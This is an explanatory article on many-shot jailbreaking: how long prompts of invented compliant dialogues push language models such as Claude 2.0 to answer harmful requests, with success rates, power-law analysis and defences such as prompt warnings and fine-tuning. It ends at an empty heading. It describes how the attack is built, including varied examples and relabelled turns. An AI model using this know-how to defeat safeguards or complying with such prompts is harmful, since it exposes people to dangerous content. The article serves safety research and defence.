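# Many-shot jailbreaking and the origins of Anthropic's safeguards research

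## The attack described in April 2024 and how well it worked

Many-shot jailbreaking is a way of getting a large language model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then puts the real request at the end. The AI company Anthropic published the method on 2 April 2024, with measurements on its own model Claude 2.0 and on models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. With eight invented exchanges in the prompt, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to at most about 1% of dangerous questions. With 205, the share rose to between 39% and 73%, depending on the subject.

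Given everything in its prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software picks a token and repeats the step. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of writing, so it can continue nearly any kind of document, including harmful ones. They then fine-tune it into an assistant, either on sample conversations with good answers (supervised learning) or by rewarding answers that people or other models rate higher (reinforcement learning). Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It makes refusals much more likely but generally leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and a jailbreak is a prompt that makes refusals less likely again.

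Many-shot jailbreaking does this through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. If a prompt lists a dozen English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually supply the French. Researchers call each example a shot. Customers routinely rely on in-context learning to adapt a model to a job without retraining it.

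The number of examples depends on the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At the start of 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. In May, Claude's window grew from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, or about 75,000 words, according to Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023). The programmer Simon Willison (2023) reported on his blog that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then reached 128,000 and that Claude 2.1 passed it in November with 200,000. By April 2024 some models accepted a million tokens or more, which Anthropic's blog post on the attack, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), equates to several long novels.

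### Earlier attacks with a handful of examples

Short versions of the attack were already public. In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) sorted jailbreaks by linguistic trick and called prompts that contain several misleading examples "few-shot hacking". They illustrated it with a mild case, a task of labelling sentences as positive or negative with the labels swapped. They also used "jailbreak" broadly, for any malicious input meant to pull a model away from its developer's intent, so an input that tricked a translation tool into producing the wrong language would count.

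*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and Wang, 2023) came much closer to the later attack. Its "In-Context Attack" put harmful questions with compliant answers before the target question. The first version of the paper, from October 2023, reported a test on Vicuna-7b, a small open model, with 100 harmful requests. Vicuna complied with none with no examples, 10% after one example and 44% after five.

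How well safety training resisted such short prompts depends on the model and on how many examples count as short. Anthropic reported that models still refused after a handful of invented dialogues, and the technical paper behind the blog post goes further, judging that existing training was sufficient against the short form of the attack. For GPT-4, that was true at five examples but not at ten. In a May 2024 revision of their paper, Wei and colleagues reported that GPT-4 complied with 1% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, after five examples, 46% after ten and 81% after twenty. They could not test the small open models with twenty examples, because the 4,096-token context window filled up at ten or fifteen.

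### The attack and its authors

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the technical paper, has 34 authors. Most worked at Anthropic, with others at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Stanford, Harvard and the research centre Constellation. Cem Anil conceived and led the project, Esin Durmus built the main set of harmful questions, and Mrinank Sharma worked on defences. Ethan Perez, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud shared the senior advising role. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

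The attacker collects a large number of question-and-answer pairs in which the question is harmful and the answer compliant, shuffles them, and formats them as a fabricated conversation between a user and an assistant. The attacker then adds the question they want answered and sends everything to the model as a single query. Because the model predicts text, and the assistant in this long document always complies, another compliant answer becomes a likely continuation. Anil and colleagues generated the pairs with an in-house model that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless.

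In its basic form, the attack required access to a model's programming interface (API), which lets software developers send text directly to the model. A developer using an API can supply the earlier turns of a conversation, including turns that never happened. The unmodified attack did not work in the consumer apps ChatGPT and Claude.ai because they gave users no way to insert a false history. The companies sold API access widely, so this limitation mainly excluded casual users of the chat apps.

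### Three test sets

Anil and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of undesirable behaviour, which differ a good deal in how much harm they represent.

The most serious set contained questions that break the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model generated about 10,000 of them across four categories, and the researchers checked 200 from each category by hand to confirm that a direct answer would be harmful. The second set, taken from earlier work by Perez and colleagues, contained yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. The third set contained 568 harmless questions that people had asked an assistant, on subjects such as cooking or buying a guitar, and the researchers counted how often the model answered with an insult.

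The researchers had thousands of free-text answers to score, so they automated the scoring. For the policy-breaking questions, they prompted Claude 2.0 itself with about twelve hand-labelled examples and had it classify responses as refusals or potentially harmful answers. It was right about 98% of the time on 2,000 further examples that they had labelled by hand. They used a simpler yes-or-no prompt to detect insults.

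On the policy-breaking questions, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful responses rose as follows in two of the four categories:

| Invented exchanges in the prompt | Deception | Violent or hateful content |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.17% | 0.39% |
| 32 | 18.36% | 3.91% |
| 128 | 51.17% | 28.91% |
| 205 | 72.66% | 39.06% |

The other two categories fell in between, at 67.58% for discrimination and 57.42% for illegal or regulated goods. The researchers ended prompts of every length with the same questions, so easier questions cannot explain the rise.

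The longest prompts in this test were nearly 70,000 tokens, or roughly 340 tokens per exchange. An early-2023 window of 4,000 tokens would have held about a dozen exchanges of that length. Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 1.17% of the deception questions after eight exchanges and to 5.86% after sixteen, so the attack would have looked like a minor problem on a model with that window. But Claude 2.0 had a window of 100,000 tokens, as Willison noted when it came out in July 2023, which was large enough for the longest prompts.

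The judge was wrong about 2% of the time, so the figures of 0.39% and 1.17% in the table's first row could easily come from its mistakes and are best read as "close to zero". Errors of that size would barely change the figures in the last row. The judge also assessed only whether answers were potentially harmful, not how useful they would be to someone intending harm, so an answer full of wrong instructions could count as a successful attack.

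The attack produced insults much more easily. About eight exchanges were enough to make Claude 2.0 give insulting replies more than half the time, and 256 raised the rate above 90%. According to the paper's summary, the attack fails entirely at five exchanges and works consistently at 256, which fits the results for dangerous questions better than those for insults.

### Five models and the personality questions

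Anil and colleagues used the yes-or-no questions to compare models from different companies, namely Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B. They found that around 128 exchanges were enough to make the models adopt the undesirable answers, and that beyond that the rate of psychopathic answers came close to 100%. Llama 2 is a partial exception because its context window of 4,096 tokens limited the number of exchanges it could take. Google's models are missing because their interface did not return the probabilities needed for the researchers' second measure of success, which they used to find that the attack strengthens along a power law.

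The five-model test is good evidence that the weakness was not specific to one company's training method, but weaker evidence that it was dangerous. After a hundred questions with the malign answer filled in, a model needs no harmful knowledge to continue the pattern with a one-word answer, such as "yes" to a question about manipulating people. The paper has no comparable five-model test for the policy-breaking questions, where the answers are paragraphs long and the stakes are higher.

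### Examples from other topics

Wei and colleagues had already found, in prompts with a few examples, that the examples need not share a topic with the final question. If they had to, the attack would be of little use to someone seeking dangerous technical knowledge, who presumably lacks it and so could not write a hundred sample answers that contain it.

Anil and colleagues tested this with longer prompts, keeping deception as the subject of the final question and changing the examples. The attack failed when every example came from the discrimination category. When the examples came from all the categories except deception, it worked about as well as it did with examples about deception. The attack seems to depend on variety, because a broad set of examples shows an assistant that complies in general rather than on one subject.

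Deception was a favourable case. When the researchers repeated the experiment targeting each of the four categories, mismatched examples weakened the attack on most of them, although success still rose steadily with the number of exchanges. The researchers suggested that a sufficiently long and varied prompt might be a "universal" jailbreak, one script that works for almost any request. Their data make this plausible but do not establish it, because the four categories are all ordinary usage policy violations of fairly similar kinds, and the experiment did not isolate the case that motivated it, in which the final question calls for specialist knowledge and the examples contain none.

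### A second test on a public benchmark

All of these results came from test sets that Anthropic's researchers had assembled or adapted. As a check, a separate part of the team, led by Rajashree Agrawal of Constellation, wrote its own code and ran the attack on HarmBench, a public benchmark from 2024 for comparing jailbreaks. They used the benchmark's 200 standard requests, which range from harassment and misinformation to computer crime and chemical and biological weapons.

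Claude 2.0 had been among the most robust models in the benchmark's original tests. The best earlier black-box method (one that needs no access to a model's internals) was PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. PAIR succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 2% of requests, while many-shot jailbreaking with 128 exchanges succeeded on 31%. The replication also confirmed that varied examples help. Anil and colleagues found that combining the attack with other jailbreaks could make it work with shorter prompts.

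The two percentages come from different judges. The benchmark's creators used their own classifier, and Agrawal's group used GPT-4. The two judges agreed on 91% of a large sample of responses, and when they disagreed, usually only the benchmark's classifier had flagged the response as harmful. Using GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have inflated the new attack's success rate. The breakdown by subject has a different problem. The categories with the lowest success rates also had the fewest distinct requests in the benchmark, so they supplied the fewest examples for the prompts. Agrawal's group warned against reading a low rate in such a category as a sign that the model was safe there.

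The 31% rate is lower than the 65% that Wei and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on the same benchmark with only twenty examples. However, GPT-4 complied with 11% of those requests without any attack, and the two groups built their examples differently. The comparison therefore mostly shows how much the starting point varied between models.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The main experiments used Anthropic's own code, data and models, and the authors acknowledged in the conference checklist that outsiders could not fully reproduce them. The HarmBench run is more open because the benchmark is public, but the people who ran it are co-authors, and they called it an "unofficial attempt" at replication. The closest outside support comes from Wei and colleagues, a separate group, whose figures for GPT-4 rise steeply between five and twenty examples.

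Anil and colleagues also reported no error bars. They argued that seeing the same trend on several datasets was worth more than a precise figure on one. That is a fair defense of the trend, but it leaves the uncertainty of each individual number unclear. Every success rate they list for the policy-breaking questions is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each rate is based on 256 questions. With a sample of that size, chance alone could move a rate near 50% by about six percentage points in either direction. The rise in deception from 1% to 73% is far too large to be explained by chance. The last increase for discrimination, from 64.45% at 128 exchanges to 67.58% at 205, is small enough that it could be, so their remark that they saw no plateau is less secure for that category than for the other three.

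These results are for models that their developers have long since replaced. Anthropic retired the Claude 2 models on 21 July 2025, according to the AI Tools History Archive's *Anthropic Claude 2 and Sonnet 3 models*, which cites the company's documentation. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that requests to retired models fail, so researchers outside the company can no longer rerun the central experiments on the original model.

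## Why more examples work better: the power law

The first eight invented exchanges barely raised the attack's success rate on dangerous questions with Claude 2.0. Anil and colleagues used a second measure that does detect the effect of these early examples, and found that it follows a simple curve from the first few examples to the last.

### Measuring progress before the attack succeeds

The measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a particular response. A probability of 37% is an NLL of 1, and a probability of one in a million is an NLL of about 14. Anil and colleagues took a harmful question with a ready-made harmful answer, put other such pairs in front of it, and recorded the probability the model assigned to that answer. They then averaged over many questions.

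If a few examples raise the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a researcher who samples several hundred answers with and without the examples will almost certainly see only refusals. But the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful answer falls from about 14 to about 9. Measuring NLL also takes little compute, because a single pass over a prompt with 100 exchanges gives the NLL of each of the 100 answers.

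The drawback of NLL is that it measures only how likely the model is to produce one exact wording. It adds up over the tokens of an answer, so it stayed in the hundreds for the paragraph-long answers to dangerous questions, even at 64 exchanges. At that point Claude 2.0 was already complying with more than a third of the deception questions in its own words. NLL translates directly into a success rate only for one-word answers, such as those to the yes-or-no personality questions.

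A falling NLL can also mislead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, compared NLL with success rate on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. NLL fell steadily as they added examples, while the success rate stayed close to zero at most prompt lengths. Part of a fall in NLL may occur because the model has picked up the style of the sample answers and predicts their wording better, without being any more likely to comply. NLL is therefore good for finding a trend early, but success rates are still needed to tell whether the trend has led to harmful answers.

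### The fitted law

Anil and colleagues found that NLL depends on the number of examples, n, as follows:

NLL = C n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve, which reflects how unlikely the harmful response is at the start. The exponent α sets how fast further examples make that response more likely. K is a floor that the NLL approaches as the prompt gets longer. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and C sets its intercept and α its slope. A positive K makes the line flatten out at the right.

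The power law held on every task in the main experiments. On the psychopathy questions, the results for all five models formed straight lines once there were enough examples. The four categories of dangerous questions had similar exponents, although their subjects had little in common.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the distinction between C and α matters. If the attack counts as working when the NLL falls to 1, a probability of about 37%, and K is zero, it needs C raised to the power 1/α examples.

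| C | α | K | Examples needed (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough: NLL stays at 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | No number is enough: NLL stays above 2 |

Doubling C makes the attacker's prompt four times as long in the second row and sixteen times as long in the fourth. Either increase hinders the attack while context windows are short. But the largest windows grew about 250-fold between early 2023 and April 2024, so a developer relying on the sixteenfold increase would have lost that protection within that period. Raising the intercept C delays the attack, but stopping it at every prompt length requires flattening the slope to zero or raising the floor K above the level at which the attack works. Anil and colleagues therefore judged safety training mainly by its effect on the exponent.

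The power law also makes forecasts possible. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), a later paper on defences, fits the same kind of curve to estimate how a model would respond if its context window had room for more examples. Such forecasts assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond the measured range.

### Ordinary learning from examples

Anil and colleagues suspected that the attack works by the same mechanism as other in-context learning. They tested models on six harmless question-answering datasets, covering trivia, logic, common sense and popular misconceptions, and measured the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers as they added solved examples. The negative log-likelihood followed power laws on these datasets as well.

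The comparison suggests a shared mechanism, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers ran the harmless tasks on the base model for Claude 2.0, before any fine-tuning, but ran the main attacks on the finished assistant. Many unrelated processes also produce power laws, so a shared curve is only modest evidence of a shared mechanism. If the mechanism is the same, a change that stops a model from learning harmful behaviour from its prompt could also stop it from learning useful behaviour.

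A second experiment varied the format of the dialogue. A developer might try to detect the attack by looking for a long run of "user" and "assistant" labels in one prompt. The researchers swapped the two labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", and measured insulting replies. Each change moved the intercept and left the slope about the same. The altered prompts seemed to work somewhat better than the standard ones, possibly because they looked less like the conversations used in safety training.

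The researchers also examined how the model processed unfamiliar labels. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity at the user label and at the assistant label across 1,000 ordinary conversations. They then replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the activity at "banana" came to resemble that at the user label, and the activity at "orange" that at the assistant label. The model had learned the new format from the prompt, which fits the idea that in-context learning drives the attack.

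### A toy model of the curve

To see how a power law could arise, Anil and colleagues worked out a simplified model of the process. It centres on an attention head, a component that collects information from earlier tokens and combines it as a weighted average. The toy model has three stages:

1. The early layers of the network condense each example into its last token.
2. One attention head in a middle layer gives equal weight to each of those tokens and passes their average to the final question.
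3. The later layers produce an answer from the question and that average alone.

Each example then acts as a noisy reading of the task. If the attacker draws the examples at random, the average of n readings varies around the true mean with a variance proportional to 1/n, just as a poll becomes steadier with more respondents. The probability of a harmful answer is a smooth function of this average. When the function is expanded around the true mean, the first-order term averages to zero because the errors do, which leaves a second-order term proportional to the variance. The gap between the expected success rate and its limit therefore shrinks as 1/n. As long as that limit is above zero, the NLL approaches its own limit at the same rate, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

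The paper describes another way to reach the same result. The head always puts some of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, and that share also shrinks roughly as 1/n as the prompt grows.

The researchers did not test either mechanism on a real model. Their measurements also give a reason for doubt, because the toy model yields an exponent of 1 for every network, while the exponents they measured varied with model size. The derivation shows that something as simple as averaging can generate a power law, but not whether language models generate one that way.

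### Larger models

Anil and colleagues measured the effect of size on models from the Claude 2.0 family with different numbers of parameters, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Larger models had larger exponents on the insults test, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful reply. The researchers called this worrying because it suggests that the attack becomes more effective as models get bigger.

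An appendix to the same paper points to a different relationship. The researchers tried two refinements of the law on an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. The first, a "bounded" power law, gives a finite value when the prompt contains no examples, whereas the basic law gives infinity. It fit the psychopathy results well even for short prompts, though the researchers acknowledged that its extra parameter might be the reason. The second, a "double scaling law", adds a term for the number of examples to a term for model size. In this version, a larger model has a lower floor, and the exponent does not depend on size.

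The double law fitted two harmless datasets, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), but did not fit the psychopathy questions. The larger exponents are therefore more relevant to jailbreaking, because they come from a harmful task and a newer model family. However, they were measured on only one company's models, and the results in the appendix are a reason not to treat them as a general rule.

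### Examples as evidence

Several later papers explain the attack with Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior belief and revises it with each piece of evidence. On this view, a fine-tuned model behaves as if it were undecided between an assistant that refuses and one that complies, though it leans strongly towards refusal at first. If the odds of the compliant assistant start at 1 to 1,000 and each example doubles them, ten examples make the two about equally likely. As examples are added, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and steep around that point.

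The simplest Bayesian account doesn't predict a power law. Once a compliant assistant is the most probable hypothesis, each further example should cut the remaining doubt by a constant factor, so NLL should approach its floor exponentially, much faster than a power law allows. To account for this, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, assumed that evidence grows less than proportionally with the number of examples. They chose this assumption to match the observed power laws, and it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

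With the correction, their formula worked well. They repeated the personality tests on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples, and also pushed the model towards or away from each trait by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. This shifted the whole learning curve to shorter or longer prompts. Their predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. But yes-or-no questions suit a theory with two competing hypotheses, and free-text answers would be a harder test.

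In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues compared a Bayesian formula with the power laws. They first trained small models on artificial data, fitted each formula to the first 5% of the learning curve, and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula had an average error of 4.9% of the mean value, against 6.2% for the basic power law and 11.4% for the bounded one. They then fitted the formulas to the whole curve for seven Llama and Gemma models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The average errors were 16.3% for the Bayesian formula and 16.8% for the power law, and most differences between formulas were not statistically significant. They therefore did not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

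In their formula, the intercept reflects the model's prior for a behaviour. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had a lower prior for harmful behaviour than the version before tuning, but enough examples still overcame it.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models that also take images. Its version treats similar examples as partly redundant evidence, which would explain why Anil and colleagues needed varied examples for the attack to carry over from one topic to another. It also implies that harmless exchanges count as evidence that the assistant is one that refuses, and so should weaken the attack.

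### Length against content

Kim and colleagues found the opposite in some widely used models, the open Llama and Qwen models. They tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and varied one property at a time. When they filled the same space with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones, success depended mainly on the total length. Harmless exchanges worked as well as harmful ones or better, especially on the Llama models. A single exchange repeated hundreds of times also worked as well or better, as did meaningless placeholder text. Success often peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, rather than climbing steadily.

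Length alone cannot explain the original attack, since varied examples worked on Claude 2.0 where examples from a single other topic failed. Most of Kim and colleagues' tests also differed from that attack because they opened with an instruction telling the model that its safety rules no longer applied, which is itself a jailbreak. With an ordinary opening instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt neared its maximum length. Long filler may make the opening instruction more effective by weakening the influence of safety training, a mechanism that has little to do with learning from examples.

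One of their own checks supports this reading. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before instruction tuning, harmful examples raised the attack's success rate and harmless ones did not, as expected from in-context learning. The pattern changed only in the tuned version, and Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking. The power law may therefore fit models better when they have not been trained specifically to resist the attack.

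### Examples as temporary training

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, proposed that a prompt full of harmful examples acts like brief fine-tuning whose effect lasts only as long as the prompt. They tracked the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the end of the same harmful question while varying the number of examples before it. With one example, the activity lay in the region typical of harmful requests, which the models refuse. As the number rose to 16, the activity moved step by step into the region typical of harmless requests.

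Chen and colleagues base their mathematical argument on earlier work in which attention acts like gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. In this account, each example shifts the model's activity in roughly the direction that training on it would. The observed drift fits this account, but the derivation does not explain the power law. Its key equation averages the shifts instead of adding them up, so a hundred similar examples would move the model no further than one unless the step size also grew. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the theory is an approximation that omits details of real networks, though they used it to design a defence.

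Chen and colleagues' success rates also varied more than a single smooth law would suggest. Between 32 and 256 examples, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22% to 39.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples. Kim and colleagues had recorded almost no successes on the same Llama model at most prompt lengths. Chen and colleagues' examples were unusually uniform, with every question opening the same way and every answer set out as a list, which may account for part of the gap.

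## Telling other companies and looking for a defence

Capping the length of prompts would stop many-shot jailbreaking, but it would also prevent the long inputs that make these models useful. Before publishing, Anil and colleagues therefore tried several other defences, which involved either training the model differently or altering the prompt before it reached the model. Training only delayed the attack, while adding a short warning to the prompt nearly stopped it.

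### Training against the attack

The researchers first asked whether more of the usual safety training would be enough. They fitted the power law to snapshots of a model from several stages of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As training went on, the intercept rose, so harmful answers started out less likely, but the exponent did not fall.

Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model concentrates its probability on a few answers, which might have raised the intercept without making the model safer. To check, the researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls this concentration. The best temperature lowered the intercept only slightly compared with the rise during training, so the change in concentration explains little of that rise.

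Anil and colleagues accepted that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window, but an attacker could lower the intercept again by adding another jailbreak.

They then fine-tuned the model on the attack itself, using up to about 1.07 billion tokens. Each training prompt contained one to ten examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which gave eight combinations, but the answer to the final question was always harmless. When they tested the model on prompts with up to 30 examples, the intercept had risen again and the slope for harmful answers had stayed about the same.

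The slope for harmless answers did change. After enough training, adding harmless examples to the prompt no longer made a harmless answer more likely, because the training had already made the model likely to give one. But the training had not stopped the model from learning from harmful examples in the prompt.

A reinforcement learning version, run on a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, had the same result. The researchers replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to ten examples, so that the model would sometimes comply and a second model, trained to score answers, would penalise it. Using the attack in up to half of the training prompts made no qualitative difference. The researchers did not rule out that a different kind of fine-tuning would work better.

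### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

Wei and colleagues had proposed a defence that mirrors their own attack, in which the developer puts examples of refusals before the user's prompt. Anil and colleagues tried it with 20 refusals from Claude 2.0. Against an attack containing 205 harmful exchanges, it cut the success rate only from 61% to 54%. More refusals might have helped, but the developer would have to adjust the number to the length of each attack, which the researchers considered impractical.

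Warnings worked far better. The researchers added a paragraph before the user's prompt telling the model that the question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that it was free to refuse. After the prompt, they added a sentence reminding it to reply only if doing so fitted its principles. The success rate fell from 61% to 2%, and stayed low for shorter attacks too.

The main text describes the test questions as deception questions, but an appendix describes 256 questions drawn from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because the 61% success rate in this test is much closer to the main experiments' average over the four categories, 59%, than to their rate for deception, 73%. Both of those rates are for 205 exchanges and no defence. On 256 questions, 2% is about five answers, few enough to be mistakes by the automated judge.

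Warnings around every question might make a model refuse more harmless questions or answer them less fully. The researchers left testing this to future work. They also reported no test against an attacker who knew about the warnings and wrote the prompt to counter them.

In the blog post accompanying the paper, Anil and colleagues said the drop to 2% came from a technique involving "classification and modification of the prompt". The paper describes only the added warnings and doesn't mention a step that separates suspicious prompts from ordinary ones. Such a step could spare ordinary users the warnings, but the 2% figure doesn't show how well it would work.

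### Disclosure before publication

Anthropic told its competitors about the attack before it told the public. Anil and colleagues held what they called a responsible disclosure meeting with other providers of large language models, where they presented the attack and their work on defences. They also shared the details in confidence with researchers in academia and at competing companies. By the time the blog post appeared, Anthropic had put some defences in place on its own systems and was working on others.

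The paper refers to "many" providers in one place and "some of the largest" in another. Neither the paper nor the blog post gives the date of the meeting, names the companies, or specifies what Anthropic changed in its own products or what any other company changed as a result.

In the post, Anil and colleagues gave four reasons for going public:

1. More researchers working on the problem would find a fix sooner.
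2. They wanted AI companies and researchers to get used to sharing such weaknesses openly, and they had already shared this one privately.
3. The attack was so simple, and its short versions so well known, that others would probably discover it soon.
4. Current models did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, and future models might, so it was better to deal with jailbreaks early.

The researchers acknowledged in the paper that malicious actors could easily adopt the method, but wrote that they believed the benefits of disclosure "currently outweigh" this danger. They added that few organisations were yet using language models in high-stakes fields such as defence and healthcare.

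The third reason is convincing. Wei and colleagues had published the short form of the attack six months earlier, so secrecy would probably have delayed attackers only briefly. The argument is weaker for the rest of the paper, which included other findings that would help an attacker, such as the value of using varied examples and of combining the attack with other jailbreaks.

The first reason depends on who did not already know about the attack. The companies at the meeting knew, so publication mainly informed everyone else, including potential misusers and researchers with no ties to the large developers. Some of those researchers later built defences. Chen and colleagues, at universities in China, Singapore and the United States, built theirs directly on the published attack. The fourth reason was a judgement about the models of early 2024 and would have to be made again for stronger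 models.

### A fine-tuning run that flattened the slope

In 2025 Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, a co-author of the original paper, reported in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that fine-tuning could work as a defence, although Anthropic's own attempt had not. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks that ended in a refusal or a polite answer. Others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

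In half of the attack examples, the researchers replaced the standard user and assistant labels with invented ones, because a company that hosts a model can strip the real labels from anything a user submits. An attacker would then have to make up substitutes.

They tested the model on four sets of questions, two of which came from sources they had not used in training. On three sets, adding examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. On the fourth it still did, but more slowly than before.

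The model's actual answers also improved. With 48 examples in the prompt, the original model gave appropriate answers to 3% or 4% of the questions designed to draw insults, depending on which of two AI judges scored them. On the two sets of harmful questions tested with the same number of examples, 54% to 71% of its answers were appropriate. After fine-tuning, at least 97% of the answers on these three sets were appropriate.

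The two fine-tuning experiments differed in several ways:

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Examples per attack in training | 1 to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Examples per attack in testing | 1 to 30 | 0 to 48 |
| Invented labels in training | None described | Half of the attacks |
| Slope for harmful answers | About the same | Flatter on all four sets |

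Training length can explain at most part of the difference between the two results. Ackerman and Panickssery tested the model almost entirely on lengths it had been trained on, while two-thirds of Anthropic's test range lay beyond its training range. But Anthropic's curve also sloped down within the trained range of up to ten examples, where it should have been flat if length were the whole explanation.

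Ackerman and Panickssery credited the invented labels. They wrote that the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set without them, although their main results include no run without the labels. The starting models also differed, since Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 against the attack. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can flatten the slope, at least on one small model and up to 48 examples, but it does not show why.

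The side effects were mild. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than before and was just as good at learning a new task from examples. The second result eases Anthropic's worry that any defence would damage in-context learning in general, though it comes from a single task. However, the judges preferred the original model's replies in long, ordinary conversations. On one set, they chose the original 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model about 20%, with the rest ties or unclear.

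In another version, the researchers also trained the model to predict the harmful answers inside the attack, hoping it would learn to tell the fake assistant from itself. This flattened the slopes even more, but they abandoned the idea because the model might also have learned the bad behaviour.

Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would start to work again even against the successful version, at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, for the set of questions on which the slope stayed negative. They gave the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, a quarter of that length. However, Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page covering the whole model family, lists a context window of 128,000 tokens for the 8-billion-parameter version, as does NVIDIA.

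The projected failure therefore falls a quarter of the way into the window, which could hold about a thousand examples of that length. The estimate is rough, because it extends a line fitted to at most 48 examples. But it means an attacker could reach that point with the model as Meta released it. The authors suggested that training on longer attacks might increase the number of examples needed.

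### What Meta and OpenAI reported

In July 2024, less than four months after Anthropic's announcement, Meta described its own training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the technical report on the Llama 3 family. Its researchers cited Anil and colleagues and said they had fine-tuned the models on unsafe examples followed by safe answers. They wrote that this "effectively" neutralised long attacks, even those with 256 examples, with little or no increase in wrongful refusals.

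The same basic method had failed at Anthropic, so Meta's claim needs scrutiny. Meta plotted results only for its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on internal tests that outsiders cannot reproduce. Each test prompt also ended with a question unrelated to the examples before it. Anil and colleagues had found that mismatched examples weaken the attack on most topics, so Meta's test may have been easier to pass than theirs.

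Ackerman and Panickssery found that the smallest model in the family remained vulnerable, as did Chen and colleagues. Meta's claim could still be true of the largest model, since the company's researchers noted that smaller models need a larger share of safety data to be equally safe.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI investigated whether a model could resist the attack by thinking for longer. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, they tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that reason at length before they answer. Nine months after Anthropic made the method public, they noted that their models "are not trained to resist" many-shot attacks.

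In the main tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic or mathematics problem while a long run of examples pushed it towards a wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct result plus one. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the model used more computation for reasoning. In some cases the rate rose at first, apparently because a model that reasons very little cannot work out the pattern the attacker wants it to follow.

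Attacks on these tasks were easier to defend against than a real jailbreak. The researchers had told the model to ignore everything between two markers, and the attacker could write only between them. In an ordinary jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and the model has no such instruction.

The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on requests for harmful help, or up to 25% when the researchers reworded the requests in the past tense. More reasoning did not clearly help. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to the questions, many of which were so ambiguous that human judges disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. That is plausible, and a rate under 5% leaves little room for improvement, so the evidence that longer reasoning works as a defence comes mostly from arithmetic.

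The same team found that they could undermine the defence with text that discouraged the model from reasoning for long. Adding this text to an attack with 64 examples made the attack much more effective against o1-mini. The larger o1-preview's reasoning was harder to shorten, and the model resisted the attack better.

### One refusal after the question

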